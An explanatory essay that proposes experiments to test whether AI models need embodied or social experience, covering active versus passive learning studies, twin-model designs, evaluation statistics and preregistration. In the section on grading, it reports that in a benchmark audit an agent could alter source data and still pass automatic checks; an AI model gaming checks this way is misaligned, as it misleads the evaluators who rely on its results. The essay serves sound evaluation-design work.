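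The forum post *A Proposed Test to Determine the Extent to Which Large Language Models* suggests a physical test. A model sees a table through a camera and types commands to move a robot arm, for example to sort colored blocks into buckets. The objects and commands vary, and the researchers keep the details secret until the test. People do the same tasks by typing commands for the same arm, so their dexterity gives them no advantage. In another version, a person describes the table to the model, which separates planning from vision.

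This is a good test of whether a model can use its knowledge in an unfamiliar setting. But it can't show whether the model needed experience to get that knowledge unless researchers also control its training.

### Watching and acting

In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in darkness except during training. As one kitten walked around an apparatus, its movements carried a second kitten on a trolley, so both saw much the same things. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, report that only the walking kittens passed tests such as avoiding an apparent drop. They compare robots trained on recordings of remote control to the kittens on the trolley, although the recordings can include the motor commands, which those kittens never received.

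*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) reports a similar test with programs learning Atari games. An active program played, and a passive one learned from exactly the same data. The passive program generally failed to learn to play well, mainly because it misjudged moves the active program had rarely made. Even when it started as a copy of a trained player, it soon got worse in all but the easiest games. It did relatively better when the active program played more randomly, so recordings with more mistakes might narrow the gap.

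*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to expect more from learning by watching. An agent learned by imitating an expert, who changed each of five variables to see what it affected, then used the results to reach a goal. In training, one particular variable never influenced another. In the test it did, and the agent discovered the link by experimenting and earned close to the maximum reward. It had learned how to experiment from records alone, but it had to be able to act during the test.

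A version for care work could use a simulated gripper that pulls sleeves over jointed arms of varying stiffness. One copy of a model would control the gripper, and a second would receive the same images, forces, actions and results in the same order. A third would get only the images. A fourth would get ten times as many complete recordings, including clumsy attempts. Each copy would then have 20 tries with a new sleeve and answer questions about what went wrong.

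If the fourth copy caught up with the active one, acting would be a shortcut. If it never caught up, even with more recordings, that would support the necessity view, at least in practice. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) reports a result that fits the shortcut view. Adding 500 episodes chosen for what they would reveal about actions gave a world model the same performance as training on 300,000 expert episodes.

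*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) comes closest to this design with language models. Pairs of identical small models trained on the same prewritten answers in a button game and received the same number of rewards. For one model, the rewards always followed a particular pair of answers, while for the other they were unrelated to the answers. When both then learned a new task, the model with consistent rewards improved by 8.7 percentage points more in the early stages, and it did better in all 16 pairs.

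Neither twin chose its answers in that experiment, although Schulz calls the benefit an effect of control. The benefit came from a reliable link between answers and results, which a recording can also contain. In the sleeve experiment, the passive twin should therefore see the result of every action. Otherwise the active twin might do better because it had better feedback.

### A body alone and a social life alone

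The last design separates physical experience from social experience. Four copies of a model would spend six months in different conditions. One would control a robot in an unoccupied flat, where it could handle clothes, cups and furniture but talk to nobody. Another would exchange messages with care home staff, keep notes and receive corrections, but have no camera or robot. A third would split its time equally between these two conditions, and a fourth would do office exercises on a computer. All four would receive the same amount of feedback.

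Each copy would then answer questions about physical tasks, practical know-how and social rules, half of them about that home and half about an unfamiliar one. If social understanding depends on having a body, the robot's experience should improve answers about embarrassment or privacy, even though the robot met nobody. If it depends on taking part in a community, the copy that exchanged messages should do better on those questions. If that copy did better only on questions about its own home, it would have learned local facts rather than general tact.

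A human who runs errands for the model, as in Ma and Narayanan's thought experiment, could spoil the comparison by passing on physical experience in messages such as "the sleeve caught, so I turned her wrist." Researchers would have to record these messages and compare results with and without them. The base model was also already trained on a great deal of text about people, so the experiment could measure only what further social contact adds.

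### How many tasks the experiment needs

Suppose researchers compare two copies of a model, one with embodied training and one with an equal amount of film. Both attempt the same 800 tasks, of which 400 involve documented objects and 400 involve undocumented ones. The pass rates below are invented:

| | Well documented | Poorly documented |
|---|---|---|
| Without embodied training | 80% | 50% |
| With embodied training | 82% | 60% |
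| Gain | 2 points | 10 points |

The difference of differences is (60 − 50) − (82 − 80) = 8 points. This is how much more the embodied training helped where text was scarce. To see whether chance could explain it, researchers calculate its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary with a new sample of tasks. If the four cells contained unrelated tasks, it would be:

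√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 400] = 0.045, or 4.5 points.

The 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −1 to 17 points, so the true effect could be zero. An effect usually has to be about 2.8 standard errors for an experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, which would be 12.5 points here.

But both copies attempt the same tasks, and comparing them task by task removes much of the noise, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Say that on the poorly documented tasks, the embodied copy passes 70 that the other fails and fails 30 that the other passes. On the well-documented tasks, these numbers are 28 and 20. For each kind of task, the variance is the share of tasks on which the copies differ, minus the square of the gain:

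√[((100/400 − 0.10²) + (48/400 − 0.02²)) / 400] = 0.030, or 3 points.

The interval now runs from about 2 to 14 points, which excludes zero. The experiment could reliably detect an effect of about 8.4 points, but real effects may be smaller. *ActiveWAM* (2026) reports a two-by-two experiment in which a robot gained about 5 points more from a method for using its visual history when it could also control its head. Detecting an effect of that size here would take roughly 1,130 tasks of each kind.

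Even a standard error of 3 points is optimistic, because several tasks would involve the same object and wouldn't be independent. *evalci* (2026) cites work showing that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling of the same item. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found typical reported standard errors to be 40 to 60 percent too small. If that were true here, the real standard error would be 5 to 7.5 points, and an 8-point effect could easily be chance.

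Training also adds randomness. If the effect had a standard deviation of 4 points across pairs of training runs, the standard error for a single pair would rise from 3 to 5 points. With eight pairs, it would be about 3.3. Eight pairs could cost far more than a few hundred extra tasks, but extra tasks would not reduce the error that comes from training only one pair.

Comparing gains in percentage points can also mislead when one group of tasks is easier, because that group has fewer failures to remove. In the example, embodied training removed 20 percent of the failures on poorly documented tasks and 10 percent on well-documented ones. By this measure, the gain on poorly documented tasks was twice as large, whereas in percentage points it was five times as large (10 against 2).

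### What could produce a false result

Extra data of almost any kind may improve a model. In *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) review 105 papers on robots and other embodied agents that use language. They warn that when such an agent improves, the cause may be better perception or broader robot data rather than better-grounded language. Matched comparisons that isolate what language contributed are feasible, since 85 of the papers included one. Only 30 showed an agent observing a result and changing its next action because of it.

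Even invented objects stop being undocumented if researchers publish the test and descriptions of the objects end up in the training text of later models. Researchers should keep some objects unpublished and make new ones for each round.

Grading can fail in less obvious ways. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) audited the automatic checks for 25 software tasks. In 13 of them, an agent could alter the source data and still pass. One task was to upload a user list, but the checks only confirmed that the program ran and produced a non-empty file. A test of dressing advice would have the same flaw if it checked that an answer mentions the stiff arm but not that the instructions work.

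A language model used as a grader may make the same mistakes as the model it grades. If it reversed 10 percent of verdicts at random, the 8-point effect would shrink to 6.4. Approving fluent but physically impossible advice would be a worse problem, because such advice is probably most common on the poorly documented tasks. People should therefore try out a random sample of the answers on a mannequin or with a volunteer, without knowing which copy wrote them.

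### Agreeing on the test in advance

Quigley and Maynard want researchers to state what would count as success before judging whether a system's words are grounded. Researchers would also switch off the mechanism that supposedly connects words to things and check whether performance drops. A system could pass a test of referring to objects and fail one of social use. Separate tests would suit the care home, where a model may correctly identify which cardigan the manager means but misjudge whether to mention it to the daughter.

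Preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and analysis plan before collecting data, would help too. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) reports that, in studies of people, some of the effects that first supported embodied theories of language depended heavily on the task and others failed to replicate.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design an experiment together. Nobody appears to have run one on whether AI needs embodied experience. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), published in *Nature*, is a model from consciousness research. Chalmers helped develop its predictions, along with Stanislas Dehaene, Giulio Tononi and others. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reported that the five-year project had produced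 no winner, though it could claim some progress.

A collaboration on embodiment would have the advantage that its participants could control what the models learn. Before training, they could agree that an effect above 8 points would count for the practical necessity view and one below 3 points would count against it. The experiment would have to be larger than the one in the example, because with a standard error of 3 points, even an estimate of zero would rule out only effects larger than about 6 points.
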